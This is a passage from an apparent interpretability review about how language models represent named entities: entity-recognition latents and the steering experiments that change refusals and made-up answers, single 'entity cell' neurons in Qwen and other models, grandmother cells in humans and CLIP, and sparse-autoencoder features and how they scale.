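Ferrando and colleagues found almost no correlation on web text between the latents' activity and the probability the model had given each token (at most 0.07), which is evidence against the explanation that the latents only track how predictable the words of a name are. They also tested the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. In Gemma 2 2B, the unknown-entity latent fired on 53 percent of the titles and the known-entity latent on 6 percent. In Llama 3.1 8B, a model from Meta, its own unknown-entity and known-entity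 latents fired on 76 and 13 percent.

### Making the model refuse or invent

To test whether the latents affect behaviour, the researchers *steered* the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, adding a multiple of a latent's direction d to the residual stream h:

h ← h + αd

Each direction was added at the last token of the name and at the tokens that end the user's question. On 100 questions about unknown entities, adding the unknown-entity direction raised the refusal rate to almost 100 percent for every type of entity. Changing the weights so that no layer could write along this direction made refusals much rarer. Adding the known-entity direction reduced refusals only slightly, but it made the model invent facts about Wilson Brown, a non-existent player it would otherwise have declined to discuss.

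The refusal rate of almost 100 percent is for entities that the model did not know. For known entities, the evidence is an example in which Gemma refused to answer about a famous basketball player and a test in Llama 3.1 8B. In the Llama test, adding the unknown-entity direction also increased refusals, but adding the known-entity direction did not reduce refusals.

Ferrando and colleagues propose that the signal works partly through attention. Two heads in Gemma 2 2B, in layers 18 and 20, extract attributes from names. For the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, one promoted "Clippers" and "Raptors", and the other promoted "NBA" and "basketball". Both attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Adding the unknown-entity direction to a known name reduced this attention, so less of what the model had retrieved about the entity should reach the end of the prompt.

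Across all later heads in Gemma 2 2B, the unknown-entity latent reduced attention to the name significantly more than nine of ten random latents did. In the larger Gemma 2 9B, it outperformed only one of ten random latents, although the second-ranked latent outperformed nine.

### Michael Jordan and Michael Batkin

The Gemma study does not trace what activates the recognition signal. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) investigate this in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They replaced the model's MLP layers with a cross-layer transcoder, as in the basketball example of the previous section, and followed the connections between features.

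Given the bare text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", which uses an invented name, the model continued with "Pickleball". Given the same prompt as a user's question, it apologised that it could find no record of him. A group of "can't answer" features produced the apology. Features that respond to any conversation between a user and the assistant activate this group, so refusal seems to be the default. "Unknown name" features activate the group further, and they also appear to turn on for any name.

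Features specific to Michael Jordan activate more general "known entity" and "known answer" features. These general features inhibit the "can't answer" group, and the model answers "Basketball". In this account, entity-specific features feed a generic signal that determines whether the model answers.

Activating the known-answer features for Batkin made the model name a seemingly random sport. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, the model quite consistently chose chess. Suppressing the same features for Jordan sometimes made the model answer with words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" instead of "Basketball".

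Activating the "unknown name" features did not make the model refuse to answer about Jordan, and the interventions that did work had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they found only part of the mechanism. Their method worked on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their examples from those.

### Does the model normally use this signal?

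Gemma needed strong interventions too. Ferrando and colleagues set α so that the added vector was about twice as long as the residual stream. If the two are at right angles, their sum is √5 times as long as the original stream. Each layer rescales its input to a standard size, which would reduce the original contents to about 45 percent of their former strength. Adding a vector this large could change behaviour in ways that the model's ordinary computation never does.

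Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, tested the same two latents at values that occur naturally. They paired a question about a known entity with a similar one about an unknown entity and copied the latent's value from the unknown case into the known one. If B is the rate at which the model declines to answer, the effect of this copying is

ρ = (B_known, with copied value − B_known) / (B_unknown − B_known)

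A value of 1 would mean that the latent alone accounts for the difference in behaviour, and a value of 0 would mean that it contributes nothing. Both latents transferred only a small fraction of the difference. The unknown-entity latent increased refusals only when Che and Li pushed it beyond its natural range. The test can detect effects, because it found one for a separate direction that controls the refusal of instructions.

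A further test used a broader direction, the difference between the average vector for unknown names and the average for known ones. In Llama 3.1 8B, copying its value into known cases had a strong effect, but removing it from unknown cases did little, perhaps because other parts of the network carry the same information. Gemma showed the reverse pattern. The latents are therefore good detectors of whether a model recognises a name, but there is only weak evidence that they are the switch it normally uses, which may be spread over many features.

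The default may also differ between models. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) tested Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model from Alibaba, on 784 factual questions. The model got about two-thirds of the obscure older questions wrong and refused none of them. All 147 refusals were on questions about events after its training data ended, and nearly all of those questions mention a year. This model seems to attempt an answer by default and to refuse because of the date rather than an unfamiliar name.

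Kazei also found directions that turned most wrong answers into the opening words of a refusal, but only about a third of these openings became full refusals. Forcing the model to begin with the same words worked equally well. Pushing the opposite way turned most refusals into made-up answers but left correct answers intact, so the directions control how the reply begins, not the knowledge behind it.

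### Familiar names without facts

A model can recognise a name without knowing the answer to a question about it. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it named a famous paper that he did not write. Several of the "known answer" features from the Jordan prompt were weakly active. When the researchers strongly suppressed these features, the model refused to answer.

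The same gap appears in Bielik, a family of Polish language models. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) reports that as the models got larger, the number of familiar athletes they were reliable about rose from 0 to 19 out of 42. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) accordingly treats the signal as a measure of familiarity, not of truth.

Newer models also claim to recognise people who do not exist. In *When the Text Is Silent* (2026), Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna did so for 14 to 20 percent of invented names. Both models also reliably matched slightly misspelled names to the real people, so they would probably still identify Michael Jordan from "Michael Joordan".

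### One entity, several names

The recognition signal is the same for Jordan and LeBron James, so the model has to use something else in the vector to tell them apart. Sakata and colleagues tested how well five language models do this in two difficult situations. In one, a single name refers to several entities, as "Georgia" refers to a country and a US state. In the other, one entity has several names.

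For each entity, Sakata and colleagues drew a cluster around the average of its vectors. They measured what share of the vectors inside the cluster belonged to the entity and what share of the entity's vectors fell inside, then combined the two into a score where 1 is perfect. Summarised over levels of difficulty, the score was 0.8 to 0.9 for names shared by several entities and 0.66 to 0.8 for entities with several names. The models did worst when an entity's names had little in common. Llama 2 7B scored 0.5 for the Spanish basketball team Saski Baskonia, also known as Taugrés.

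The separation develops in the early layers. In Llama 2 7B, the score for shared names rose from 0.38 at the input to 0.87 at layer 8. The vectors for the two Georgias were mixed together at the input but clearly apart by layer 8. For entities with several names, the score rose from 0.30 to 0.81 and then fell in later layers, possibly because predicting the next word interferes.

The clusters do not show that each entity has its own component. The model read every sentence twice, and the researchers took the vector from the second reading, when the whole sentence was available. Sentences about the country tend to cover different topics from sentences about the state, so vectors that held only generic topic information could also separate the two.

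### Regenerating a name from one vector

A stricter test is whether a model can write out the full name of an entity from the entity's vector alone. For "Mandelbrot", which one tokenizer splits into "Mand", "el", "bro" and "t", this means recovering the whole name from the vector at "t". *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models* tests this by feeding such vectors back into the model with a trained *task vector* that prompts it to write the name, without changing the model's own weights.

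The best result was 9 percent for random three-token sequences, compared with about 65 percent for real names, so the models do not simply store whatever tokens came before.

When the original text was also available, the success rate rose to 93 percent for names and 19 percent for random sequences. The models could then reproduce names they had never seen in training. This shows that they can identify a name as a unit and copy it, but not that they have stored a representation of the person.

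The vectors also contain information about the entity beyond its name. A linear map trained on 50 landmarks could convert a landmark's vector into one from which the model wrote the right country 74 percent of the time. Averaging the vectors of all the tokens in a name made the name easier to regenerate but the country harder to recover, so the information needed to spell a name is at least partly separate from the information about the entity. In one example, the model Phi-2 read "The City of Lights iconic landmark", and the researchers could regenerate "Paris" and "Eiffel Tower" from its later vectors, although neither name was in the text.

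### Suppressing an entity without deleting it

These results suggest that we could easily make a model act as if it had never heard of Jordan by adding the unknown-entity direction whenever his name appears. Like the added block described in the first section, this hides the facts without deleting them, so the model can answer again as soon as the steering stops.

Related people such as LeBron James would be unaffected, but only because the steering is limited to Jordan's name. The direction is the same for every entity, so adding it everywhere would make the model refuse questions about everyone. To suppress one person, the system still needs a way to detect him, including when the text describes him without naming him. Some unlearning methods, covered later, change the weights so that the model treats one entity as unknown.

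Deleting the facts about Jordan but leaving the recognition signal could cause the opposite problem. The model would still treat Jordan as familiar but have no facts to retrieve, much as with Karpathy's papers, and it might invent an answer instead of declining.

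## Single neurons that respond to one person or place

A neuron that responded only to Einstein would be the clearest evidence for the own-unit hypothesis. Neuroscientists call the brain's equivalent a *grandmother cell*, after a hypothetical cell that responds only to one's grandmother. Nautilus' *Finding the Concept That Is Jennifer Aniston in My Brain* credits the idea to Jerry Lettvin of MIT in the late 1960s. Researchers later recorded human brain cells that come close to this, and others have since looked for similar neurons in artificial networks.

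### Jennifer Aniston cells

Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005), in *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, showed pictures to eight epilepsy patients who had electrodes in their brains to locate the source of their seizures. The electrodes recorded from the medial temporal lobe, a region involved in memory. In one patient, a cell fired for all seven pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston on her own and hardly at all for the other 80 pictures. A cell in another patient responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, to a drawing of her and to the written words "Halle Berry". These look little alike, so the cell was probably responding to something more abstract.

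One electrode recorded responses to both the Sydney Opera House and the Baha'i Temple. The patient had mistaken the temple for the Opera House, so the response matched what the patient thought the building was.

The researchers did not conclude that the brain has one cell per person. They found 51 units (single cells, or small groups that the electrodes could not tell apart) that responded consistently to different pictures of the same thing, and eight of these responded to two different things. The sessions were also short, with about 90 pictures each. If each cell responded to only one of the thousands of people and objects a patient can recognise, 90 pictures would rarely include the right one. The team still found pictures that triggered responses, which suggests that each cell responds to several things.

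Quian Quiroga, Kreiman and colleagues (2008), in *Sparse but not ‘Grandmother-cell’ coding in the medial temporal lobe*, treat the neural code as sparse, with few cells responding to any one thing, but not as one cell per person. In *Gnostic cells in the 21st century*, Quian Quiroga calls these very selective neurons *concept cells*.

### Person neurons in an image model

CLIP is an OpenAI model that learns to match pictures with their captions. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) describes neurons that respond to particular people and characters, in a late layer of the half of CLIP that processes pictures. A "Spider-Man" neuron responds to photographs of the hero in costume, comic-book drawings of him, spiders, and a picture of the written word "spider".

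The person neuron studied most closely in "Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks" responds to Donald Trump. In an estimate based on about 650 hand-labelled images, Trump was the subject of more than 90 percent of the images that activated the neuron most strongly. It responded more weakly to people who had worked closely with him, such as Mike Pence and Steve Bannon. An Obama neuron also responded weakly to Michelle Obama.

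Trump was the only person for whom Goh and colleagues found a neuron in every CLIP model. CLIP represents the vast majority of people it recognises with a combination of neurons rather than a dedicated one. The Trump neuron is part of the combination for Pence, and a neuron for the television series *Friends* fires for Jennifer Aniston. A neuron can therefore be almost dedicated to one person and still help represent that person's associates. Removing the Trump neuron would probably also remove some of CLIP's information about Pence.

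This is a mixture of the hypotheses, with dedicated units for a few very famous people and combinations for everyone else. But the combinations don't always consist of features we would name. CLIP can often recognize San Francisco in a photograph, but OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons*, a summary of the same research, reports that the team found no San Francisco neuron and that the city did not break down neatly into concepts such as "California" and "city". The team suspects the information lies along a direction or in some more complex structure.

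Other neurons seem to group things by their names. One responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip. Goh and colleagues could not rule out that this grouping is a coincidence, but a neuron that seems to represent a person or place may be responding partly to the spelling of the name. This is a bigger problem in language models, which receive only text.

### A search for entity cells

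In April 2026, Yona and colleagues searched seven language models for *entity cells*, their term for MLP neurons whose detector responds to one entity and whose output helps the model recall facts about it. They chose 200 popular entities from PopQA, a set of questions based on Wikidata. The entities were 48 people, 82 places, 6 organisations and 64 others, mostly titles of films and other works.

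For each entity, they gave the model phrases such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump" and recorded the activation a of every MLP neuron at the last token of the name. Some neurons are always more active than others, so they first put the activations on a common scale:

z = (a − μ) / (σ + ε)

Here μ and σ are the neuron's average activation and standard deviation over 399 generic prompts, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. They then gave each neuron a stability score:

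S = (mean of z)² / (standard deviation of z + ε)

This formula takes the mean and standard deviation over the phrases about one entity. A neuron scores highly if the name activates it strongly and the rest of the phrase makes little difference. Because the mean is squared, a strong negative activation counts as much as a positive one. The neuron with the highest score across all layers becomes the candidate cell for that entity.

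Yona and colleagues list 100 attributes in their templates but report using only two prompts per entity, which they acknowledge can make individual results unstable. Suppose one neuron has z values of 10 and 12 on the two prompts. Its mean is 11 and its standard deviation is 1, so it scores 121. A neuron with values of 4.0 and 4.1 scores about 328, although it responds much less strongly. With only two prompts, the search can therefore pick a neuron mainly because its two values happen to be close.

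The clearest results come from Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers. For 99 percent of the entities, the top neuron was in layers 0 to 5. The two exceptions were "Power" and "Saw", titles that are also ordinary words, whose top neurons were in layers 22 and 27.

As Yona and colleagues stress, the model's architecture does not force the cells into early layers, but the score used to find them may favour those layers. The phrases about an entity differ only in the words before its name, and a neuron at the name's last token can respond to those words only after attention has carried information about them there. Less of this has happened by the early layers, so neurons there should vary less from phrase to phrase, whether or not they represent the entity. This effect is not strong enough to determine the result by itself, since the cells found with the same score in the non-Qwen models were spread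 over more layers and were generally deeper.

### Suppressing a cell

To test whether the model uses a cell, Yona and colleagues multiplied the cell's activation by a number α, which they lowered in steps from 1 (no change) to −3. They measured recall by the log-probabilities of correct answers, scaled so that the unmodified model scores 1. The baseline for this scale comes from replacing the entity's name with unfamiliar names.

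The cell for Barack Obama is neuron 10941 in layer 2. At α = −3, recall about Obama fell from 1.0 to 0.123, while recall about Trump fell only to 0.996. The model still continued the prompts fluently. Trump is a reasonable control because he and Obama share generic features such as "American" and "president". If the cell had represented one of those features, recall about Trump should have fallen sharply too. Michelle Obama would be a harder test, since she shares a surname and many associations with her husband.

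Across all 200 entities, 131 cells passed a test of this kind, which required a substantial loss for the entity without general damage to the model. Yona and colleagues call these cells trustworthy. They include the cells for 56 of the 82 places but only 26 of the 48 people. Fame does not seem to explain which cells passed. Those for the wrestler Chris Jericho and the city of Turin passed, while those for George Washington, Muhammad Ali and Italy did not.

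None of the 16 cells in layer 0 passed. Several belong to long names that end in a common word, such as *Back to the Future* and the Brussels Capital Region. For these names, the search may have found a neuron for the last word.

Yona and colleagues treat suppression as a test of whether the model depends on the neuron, but a negative α does more than switch the neuron off. Setting α = 0 removes the neuron's usual contribution to the residual stream. Setting α = −3 adds three times that contribution in the opposite direction, which is four times as large a change as switching the neuron off.

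Suppose recall about Obama depends on a direction e, and the cell contributes 1 unit along e while other neurons contribute 2. Switching the cell off lowers the total from 3 to 2, and the model may still answer correctly. Setting α to −3 makes the cell contribute −3 units, which cancels the other neurons' contribution and lowers the total to −1. Recall would then fail even though the cell normally supplies only a third of the signal.

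The experiment's range of α includes zero, but the figure of 0.123 is for α = −3. It shows that this one neuron can, surprisingly, disrupt recall about Obama with almost no effect on recall about Trump, but not that the model would forget Obama without the neuron.

### Activating a cell without the name

The opposite test, in which a placeholder X replaces the name in a question, asks whether one neuron can supply what the name normally does. At the position of X, Yona and colleagues first put in an average-entity vector. They then set the cell's activation to

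m + α(v − m)

where m is its value in the average vector and v is its value when the real name is present. In this test, α = 1 gives the neuron its normal value for the entity, and larger numbers exaggerate its difference from the average.

The researchers asked two questions about each entity whose cell had passed the suppression test, 262 in all. An answer counted as correct if its first token was among the model's five most likely next tokens. Qwen got only 109 right with the real name present, so the comparison uses only those questions. With the average vector alone, the model got 1.8 percent right. Activating the entity's own cell raised this to 63.3 percent, while activating a different entity's cell left it at 1.8 percent.

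Activating one neuron usually worked as well as activating several. A single neuron was enough for 41 of the 79 entities in this subset, and several of the top-ranked neurons were enough for 42.

Before the neuron contributes anything, the average vector already resembles the vector of an entity, so later layers can process it as one, and the question asks for a spouse. The 1.8 percent score shows that this generic content can't produce the answers by itself. But the experiment doesn't show that one neuron could produce Obama's representation from nothing. Yona and colleagues describe the neuron as moving an existing entity representation in a particular direction.

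They also chose the strength separately for each entity, taking the best of nine values of α from 1 to 200. This gives the test nine chances to succeed for each entity, and they acknowledge that the result may be optimistic. At the highest values, the neuron is far outside its normal range. One of the recognition latents in Gemma increased refusals only when researchers pushed it beyond its natural values, so results at high α call for caution. A test at a fixed α of 1 would better show what the neuron normally does.

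Another possible explanation is that a neuron promotes words that often appear near Obama's name, such as "Michelle", whatever the question. Some of those words would count as correct answers because the scoring allows five guesses and checks only the first token. Yona and colleagues mention this priming as a limitation. Asking many different questions about each entity would help rule it out, because a fixed list of associated words could not answer them all.

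Even so, the gap between 63.3 and 1.8 percent is hard to explain if entities are only sums of generic features with no neuron of their own. The gap fits the identifier hypothesis well, since an early neuron adds one vector and later layers turn it into facts such as a person's spouse or birthplace. Yona and colleagues describe these neurons as access points to facts stored elsewhere in the network.

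But even if the Obama cell responds only to Obama, the vector it writes could be a sum of generic features, such as "president", "American" and "Democrat". Checking this would require breaking that vector down or following the features that later layers derive from it.

### The entity or the wording of its name

If a cell represents Obama rather than the string "Barack Obama", other ways of naming him should activate it too. Yona and colleagues repeated the search with altered names. Most misspellings and rephrasings of "Barack Obama" led to the same top cell as the original name. The acronym "FBI" and the agency's full name also shared a top cell, as did versions of "Paris" in several languages and scripts.

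The FBI and Paris results are more impressive than those for misspellings. A misspelled name still shares many letters, and often some tokens, with the original, but "FBI" shares almost nothing with "Federal Bureau of Investigation". Some process before or within the neuron must link these forms. After Qwen2.5-7B was trained further to follow instructions, 190 of the 200 entities kept exactly the same top neuron.

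The full list of cells complicates this picture, because some different entities have the same one:

- Japan and the Empire of Japan share neuron 7726 in layer 1.
- Troy and Helen of Troy share neuron 17460 in layer 2.
- Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid share neuron 10473 in layer 2.

The names in each pair end in the same word, and the search uses only the last token of a name. Japan and the Empire of Japan are arguably one country at different times, but Helen of Troy is a person while Troy is a city, and a football club is different from the city it plays in.

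The cells do not depend on the last word alone, because Mexico and New Mexico have different cells. They may respond to the last word and the word just before it, which is consistent with all four pairs. The search phrases all begin with "The origin of", so "Troy" comes directly after "of" in both "The origin of Troy" and "The origin of Helen of Troy". The same is true of Japan and the Empire of Japan. "Madrid" follows "of" in one phrase and its Spanish equivalent, "de", in the other, whereas "Mexico" follows "of" in one phrase and "New" in the other.

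Among the shared cells, the Troy cell passed the suppression test for Troy but not for Helen. It was the most stable neuron at the end of Helen's name, but the model seems to recall facts about her mostly without it. The Madrid cell passed for both the city and Atlético de Madrid, so suppressing it to remove the club from the model would also damage what the model can recall about the city.

Many of the other entities have names that are ordinary words. The cells for *Cars*, *Frozen*, *Up* and *Friends* all passed the suppression test. A model can't answer a question about *Frozen* without processing the word "Frozen", so a neuron that represented only the word could also pass the test. The list also has a single cell for Georgia, although the name could mean the country or the US state.

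A cell that responds to a word or phrase in any language or spelling would explain both the shared cells and most of the robustness to other names, since "Paris" in another script is still the same word. Two tests would distinguish such a cell from one that responds to the entity. One is to use the same name for different entities, for example by placing "Georgia" in sentences about Tbilisi and in sentences about Atlanta. The other is to describe an entity without its name, as in "the 44th president of the United States", and check whether the Obama cell becomes active.

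If the model retrieves facts about Obama from such descriptions without using his cell, suppressing the cell would not block all access to those facts. The suppression in this study is also temporary, like steering.

### Weaker results in other models

Yona and colleagues found candidate cells in all seven models, which is unsurprising because some neuron always has the highest score. Far fewer of those cells had the expected effects outside the Qwen2.5 models. In the table below, a cell passes the activation test if activating it gives the right answer at least 30 percent of the probability it has with the real name, and clearly more than activating no cell or the wrong one. For this test, the researchers activated up to five neurons per entity.

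| Model | Cells that passed suppression, of 200 | Of those, entities that passed activation |
|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral 7B | 40 | 5 |

Far fewer neurons passed the first test in OLMo than in Qwen2.5-7B, but 62 percent of those passed the second, compared with 57 percent in Qwen. Suppressing neurons was less selective in OLMo, though, because it also reduced recall about the control entity. In Llama and Mistral, only one neuron in eight passed the activation test. Across these four models, altered names led to exactly the same neuron in 30 to 50 percent of attempts.

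Results were mixed even within the Qwen family. In Qwen3-8B, the top cells were again mostly in early layers, but the comparison between Obama and Trump was noisy. The researchers therefore used London and Paris, which separated more cleanly.

We don't know why Qwen2.5 is different. Yona and colleagues suggest that its mix of training data may be the reason, in which case entity cells would depend on the data used to train a model. An unlearning method that targets single neurons might therefore suppress facts about Obama in one model and do little in another of the same size.

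### Why the Pythia study found no such neuron

Qwen's Obama cell conflicts most clearly with the work on athletes in Pythia 2.8B. Google DeepMind found little overlap between the neurons that mattered for different facts about Michael Jordan. A similar cell for Jordan should have mattered for all nine facts tested, from his shirt number to his role in *Space Jam*.

Differences between the models are one possible explanation. Pythia was not among the seven models that Yona and colleagues tested, and their results vary so much between model families that a failure in Pythia would not be unusual. Pythia 2.8B is also less than half the size of Qwen2.5-7B, so it has less room for neurons dedicated to a single entity.

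The two teams also intervened differently. Google DeepMind replaced each neuron's activation with its average over 1,500 athletes, which removes what is distinctive about the neuron's response but does not reverse it. If several neurons carried the same information about Jordan, removing one would have little effect, while reversing one strongly enough could cancel the rest. A Pythia neuron that looked unimportant when averaged might therefore look important when reversed, and some of Qwen's 131 cells might look unimportant if researchers replaced their activations with an average.

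The searches also covered different layers. Google DeepMind ablated neurons in layers 2 to 6, while nearly a third of the Qwen cells that passed the suppression test are in layer 1. This probably doesn't explain the whole difference in results, because Pythia could identify an athlete's sport without the layer 1 MLP, although that MLP did seem to help later attention heads distinguish athletes' names from other names.

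Fame could partly explain why Google DeepMind found no neuron-level account that worked for athletes in general. Most of the 1,500 athletes are much less famous than Obama or Paris, and a model may well have dedicated neurons for entities that appear very often in its training data. But fame doesn't explain the result of the test with nine facts, which used Michael Jordan, one of the most famous athletes.

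His name could still be a special case, since neither his first name nor his last name is enough to identify him, whereas "Obama" is nearly enough on its own. But Qwen has cells that passed the suppression test for Michael Jackson and Will Smith, whose names are just as common, so an ambiguous name does not prevent a model from having such a cell.

The two results may also be less contradictory than they look, because the teams were trying to explain different things. Google DeepMind wanted to know how five layers turn a name into a sport, and finding an entity cell would answer only part of that question. In Qwen, the Obama cell writes one vector, which other parts of the network still have to turn into a spouse's name. That later step could be as spread out as the lookup in Pythia. The low correlations between facts about Jordan remain evidence against a single access point for him in Pythia's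 layers 2 to 6, unless other neurons compensated when the researchers removed that access point.

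## Features for particular people and places in sparse autoencoders

An entity without a neuron of its own may still have its own direction, which a sparse autoencoder (SAE) might find. The best-known attempt to find such directions for people and places is *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, May 2024), which trained three SAEs on residual stream activations from the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model. Each SAE used fewer than 300 latents on an average token and accounted for at least 65 percent of the variance in those activations.

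Many latents in the two largest dictionaries were *dead*, meaning they were never active in a sample of ten million tokens.

| Latents in the dictionary | Dead | Live (approximate) | Latents for San Francisco |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million | 1 |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million | 2 |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million | 11 |

### Einstein, Rwanda and the Golden Gate Bridge

The dictionaries contained latents for many famous people, including Albert Einstein, Margaret Thatcher and Rosalind Franklin. These latents were active on descriptions of the person and on related history. Latents for countries such as Rwanda and Iceland were strongly active only on references to that country, and many were also active when a text described the country without repeating its name.

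For 82 percent of a random sample of latents from the smallest dictionary, no neuron in the earlier layers had a correlation above 0.3 with the latent. A search limited to neurons would therefore have missed most of what the SAE found. The sample covered latents of all kinds, so a few entities might still have had neurons like the Obama cell in Qwen.

Templeton and colleagues examined the latent for the Golden Gate Bridge most closely. When they gave the model the opening sentence of the Wikipedia article on the bridge in languages including Chinese, Russian and Greek, this latent had the highest average activation in every language. It also responded to photographs of the bridge, although the SAE was trained only on text. A detector for the words "Golden Gate" would not do this, so the latent is better evidence that a model represents the entity itself than the Qwen cells shared by different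 entities with similar names.

When the team fixed the latent at ten times its highest natural value, Claude described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. The latent therefore affects the output in a way that fits its label, but testing it at such a high value shows little about what it normally does.

Switching latents off is a better test of that role. The team gave Claude the prompt "Fact: The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is" and set each active latent to zero in turn, measuring how much less likely this made the right answer, Sacramento, relative to Albany. The five latents with the largest effects were for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. When the prompt asked for the biggest rival of Bryant's team, the Bryant and Lakers latents again had the largest effects, but the California and Los Angeles latents had little effect.

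Claude seems to have used something specific to Bryant along with features that it also uses for other players and places. This fits the identifier hypothesis better than the hypothesis that Bryant is represented purely as a sum of generic features, though Templeton and colleagues call the example somewhat cherry-picked. The direction of the Bryant latent could also contain shared content such as "basketball", which the next section examines.

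The latents active on the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge" are also a mixture of specific and generic. The strongest was specific to the Golden Gate Bridge. The next four responded to the word "bridge" in several languages, to phrases containing "Golden Gate", to "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges, and to famous landmarks such as Machu Picchu. Ablating only the specific latent would leave much of the generic description intact.

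### How specific is the bridge latent?

The label "Golden Gate Bridge" comes from the texts that activate the latent most strongly. To check it, Templeton and colleagues had a larger model, Claude 3 Opus, score about 1,000 examples of the latent's activity from 0 (the label is irrelevant to the text) to 3 (the label fits the highlighted words exactly). The label fitted well where the latent was strongly active and less well where it was weakly active. The texts that activated it weakly included mentions of other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and monuments elsewhere.

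Critics objected that latents activate weakly much more often than strongly, so naming a latent after its strongest examples overstates how specific it is. They read the published scores as showing that most text that activated the latent at all had nothing to do with the bridge.

The Anthropic team answers that the strongest activations affect the model's behaviour most, and that very weak ones probably mean little. They had also seen that rounding weak activations down to zero can make latents more specific without making the reconstruction much worse. This is a fair defence of the label as a description of what the latent does at full strength, but a weaker case for removing the latent, because its weak activity on Alcatraz might be noise from the SAE or might be part of how Claude represents Alcatraz. If it is the latter, switching off the latent everywhere would slightly damage that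 representation. Switching it off only above a threshold would spare Alcatraz but could miss indirect references to the bridge.

Removing the bridge latent's whole direction from the residual stream would be riskier still, because it would also remove part of the directions of similar latents. The closest included those for Alcatraz and the Presidio, a park beside the bridge, while those for Yosemite and Lake Tahoe were further away.

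A latent can also fail to respond to texts that match its label. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) tested this on Gemma 2 2B in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. They had a language model write ten texts similar to examples that activated a latent, then counted how many of the ten also activated it. On average, 92 to 94 percent of the new texts did so in dictionaries of about 65,000 latents, but 85 to 87 percent did in dictionaries of about a million. Human judges could rarely tell the texts that failed to activate the latent from the genuine examples.

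At that rate, switching off one latent to suppress a person would miss about one in seven mentions of them. The miss rate could well be higher for obscure people, because Tian and colleagues tested only latents that were active at least 15 times in 2 million tokens.

### One San Francisco latent becomes eleven

The last column of the table shows *feature splitting*, which *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) had already described in a one-layer model. One latent for San Francisco in the smallest dictionary becomes two in the next and eleven in the largest. The new latents point in similar directions to the old one but represent more specific things. Larger dictionaries also gain latents for concepts that smaller ones lack. For example, the two larger ones have a group of latents for earthquakes with no nearby counterpart in the smallest.

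The Claude model was the same in all three cases, so the number of San Francisco latents depends on the size of the dictionary, not on how many San Francisco units the network has. The bridge latent might also be a narrow piece of something broader.

Splitting also makes a concept more work to remove. Someone could switch off San Francisco in the smallest dictionary with one latent, though a crude one, but in the largest they would have to find all eleven, and any they missed would still represent part of the city. Eleven may be unusually high, since *Many Are My Names* (2026) cites measurements on other dictionaries that average 1.5 to 3 latents per feature.

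### Which entities get a latent

Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them. But in their largest sparse autoencoder, Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60 percent of the boroughs.

To test whether an entity had a latent, they gave the model its name, took the five latents most active on the last token, and had Claude describe what each one responds to. A person then judged whether any description singled out the entity. The standard was fairly lenient, since the description "mid-20th century physicists, especially Richard Feynman" would be just specific enough to count as a Feynman latent. But the test could also miss a borough's latent that was active but not among the top five. In the Kobe Bryant example, the Lakers latent had one of the largest effects on the answer but was the 70th most active across the prompt. The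 60 percent figure could therefore be too high or too low.

How often a concept appeared in the training text largely determined whether it had a latent. The team tested 100 to 200 single-word concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. In each dictionary, a concept had an even chance of a latent when its frequency was slightly below

1 / (number of live latents)

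The largest dictionary had about 12 million live latents, and its threshold was a little under one occurrence in 12 million tokens. Dead latents do not count, so a dictionary 32 times the size of the smallest lowered the threshold only about twelvefold.

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, show why training should favour common concepts. Suppose that a feature is present in a fraction p of the data, and that failing to reconstruct it costs 1 each time it appears. With a latent of its own, the SAE reconstructs it perfectly and pays only the sparsity penalty λ, which is less than 1. The latent therefore lowers the average loss by

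p(1 − λ)

The saving is proportional to p, so an SAE with N latents does best by assigning them to the N most common features. In many collections, such as the words of a language, the nth most common item has a frequency roughly proportional to 1/n. If concepts follow this pattern, the rarest concept with its own latent has a frequency proportional to 1/N, which matches the form of Anthropic's rule.

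### A concept seen once in a billion tokens

By this rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with roughly a billion live latents. If only 35 percent of the latents were live, as in Anthropic's largest dictionary, the total would have to be nearly 3 billion, about 85 times the size of that dictionary.

Llama 2 7B, for example, has 7 billion parameters and a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions. A sparse autoencoder with a billion latents, trained on that residual stream, would need about 8 trillion parameters for its encoder and decoder.

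The SAE would also need far more training text. If it needed 100 examples of a concept to learn it, a concept this rare would require 100 billion tokens. Even a latent that worked perfectly would probably look dead, because a sample of ten million tokens has only about a 1 percent chance of containing the concept.

A larger dictionary might still miss rare concepts. Some features vary continuously, like a position on a circle, and an SAE can keep lowering its loss by covering the circle with more and more narrow latents. Michaud and colleagues simulated a case where the most common feature behaved this way, and a dictionary of 100 million latents learned only 3 million features. They do not know whether real SAEs have this problem. In some of their other experiments, extra latents for a continuous feature soon stopped helping, which would leave the remaining latents free for rarer features.

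### Knowledge without a latent

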